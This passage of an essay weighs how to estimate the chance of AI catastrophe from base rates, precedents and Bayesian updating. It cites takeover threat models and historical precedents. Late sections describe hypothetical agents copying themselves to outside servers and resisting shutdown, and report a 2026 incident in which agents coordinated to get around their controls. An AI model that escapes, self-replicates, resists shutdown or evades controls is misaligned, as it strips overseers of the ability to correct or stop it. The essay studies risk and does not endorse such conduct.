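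Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters with neither a good reference class nor a theory are guessing. In a tournament held in late 2022, AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Track records can't show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving an event less than a 1% chance. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one.

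Their conclusion is about legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They would still use forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk of catastrophe were negligible.

This is a strong objection to quoting 3.75% as if it were an insurer's figure, but a weaker argument for any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would raise it. Giving up on counting past cases doesn't avoid the underlying problem either. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of it also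 affect theories that treat probability as a degree of belief or a logical relation.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities for rare and unique events. Hickman thinks they can be useful for policy, partly because they show who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true for progress, but it doesn't answer the point about track records of a hundred million forecasts for extinction.

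### Can several poor base rates support a decision?

Freitas-Groff responds to the charge of "reference class tennis" by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread between them is informative. Comparing them also shows what someone has to believe to reach a given estimate. Someone who derives a high chance of extinction from these classes has to rely mainly on what humans did to other animals.

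A wide range can be enough for some decisions. For example, a government might value avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion and consider a programme that would halve the risk. If the programme costs $100 billion, it is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.02%, and both of Freitas-Groff's overall means are above that. If it costs $5 trillion, the risk has to exceed 1%, and only one of the means is above that, so the range doesn't settle the decision. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that decisions about such risks only sometimes require a probability.

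This reasoning has two problems. First, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the classes resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent AI, the real risk could lie outside the whole range. Second, a large enough loss makes almost any precaution look worthwhile, however weak the evidence for its probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* holds that even a 1% chance of building technology humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. That is easier to accept for research than for a ban, because research costs less and can improve the estimate.

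### Is AI too different for history to apply?

By 2026 much of this argument had become a dispute about whether AI is a "normal" technology. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that the most urgent disagreements about AI policy are really about this question.

*But AI is Different*, an essay on the Substack newsletter AI Policy Takes, criticizes believers in AI risk who dismiss precedents on the grounds that a superintelligence would be different enough to escape them. If someone says a chip shortage would slow AI down, for example, they reply that a clever enough system will find a way around it. The essay argues that no evidence can count against such a claim, because any limit observed today can be said to apply only to today's systems. It says this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. It adds that historians still argue about what ended slavery,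 even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented machine deserve even less confidence.

One reader of the essay gives the best argument against applying old base rates to AI, which is that nobody could have explained how electricity or television would automate all intellectual work, while there is a much clearer account of how AI might. The fact that earlier inventions didn't do it is therefore weak evidence that AI won't. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike any earlier one, so gradual progress doesn't show that old base rates apply.

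Another commenter, which identifies itself as an AI agent, observes that grouping AI with past technologies is as hard to justify as excluding it. That seems right, but the two sides can still make progress. Someone who thinks AI is different can name a property that sets it apart, explain how that property would change the outcome, and say what people should observe if the explanation is correct. Without those details, "AI is different" could excuse any prediction. In a comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly recommends dropping the comparisons and analysing causes "inside the thing itself".

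### Precedents that give no rate

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) lists 13 ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong and finds historical cases of each. Pizarro and a few hundred men took over an empire of millions by capturing the Inca emperor and exploiting a civil war. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks dates from 1989 and has no built-in security, but nobody can switch it off to replace it.

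Such cases are counterexamples to the claims that a small, well-coordinated group could never take over a large society and that people can always turn off a system they know to be unsafe. They can't show how often either thing happens, because Miller chose them for their outcomes. The same list of 20 successful takeovers by small forces would fit a success rate of 80% if there were 25 attempts, or 1% if there were 2,000. When a reader pointed out this gap, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

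*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two questions apart by describing the pathways to a disaster first and bringing in probabilities separately:

chance of existential disaster = (chance of catastrophe × chance that it becomes existential) + chance of existential disaster without a catastrophe

The last term covers cases such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Steinhardt's record is evidence only about the chance of catastrophe. Miller's story of the East India Company shows that something like that loss of control is possible but gives no number for the term. Such numbers are often missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting risk thresholds or choosing between safeguards.

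### When the pattern has already broken

Forecasters can also trust a base rate too much. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* (2026) examines bad forecasts by AI agents, mostly ones running on Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, an agent had to forecast whether the EU would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between mid-October and the end of 2025. The EU had amended them every two or three months that year, and the agent gave a 95% probability in each of two runs. The EU made no amendment in that period. The September package had been a comprehensive overhaul timed to an October deadline, so the reason for the earlier amendments no longer applied. The agent had found this information and noted that further action might be unnecessary, but it still based its forecast on the earlier pattern.

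In another case, the agent gave a 25% chance that at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, because turnout had not reached that number in any mayoral election since 2001. But the 2025 election was competitive, unlike the earlier ones, and about 2.2 million people voted.

FutureSearch picked these examples from failed forecasts, so they don't show how often agents make this mistake. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 95% should be wrong one time in 20. But FutureSearch reports seeing this error more often than its opposite. In both examples, the useful evidence was about what caused the pattern, and it was available before the event.

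### What should change the estimate

Before applying a historical rate of catastrophe to AI, a forecaster should ask what produced that rate and whether the cause is still present. Better food production, for example, is a reason to forecast famine at less than its historical rate. An AI system that can copy itself, resist shutdown and pay for its own computing power would be a reason to expect catastrophe more often than with past technologies, none of which could do those things.

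Freitas-Groff recommends adjusting a base rate by the odds that an argument implies, which is Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 1% estimate of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99. Investigators then find that a company's agents copied themselves to outside servers and kept running for a month after the company tried to stop them. If the forecaster thinks this is eight times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, they multiply the odds by eight, which gives 8 to 99, or about 7.5%. If investigators instead find that every escaped copy stopped within hours because it couldn't obtain computing power, and the forecaster thinks this is half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the estimate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The multipliers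 are still judgements, but people can argue about them one at a time. A vivid story about a takeover should have a multiplier of about one, because people would write such stories whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

Forecasters must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If they start from the species class because AI may be more intelligent than people, they can't raise the estimate again for that reason. And they have to state which safeguards each estimate assumes.

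In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, agents coordinated with one another and got around their controls. Anyone who had thought that unlikely should somewhat raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Evidence that the agents could have kept themselves running without OpenAI's computers should raise the estimate much further, but the incident did not show that they could.
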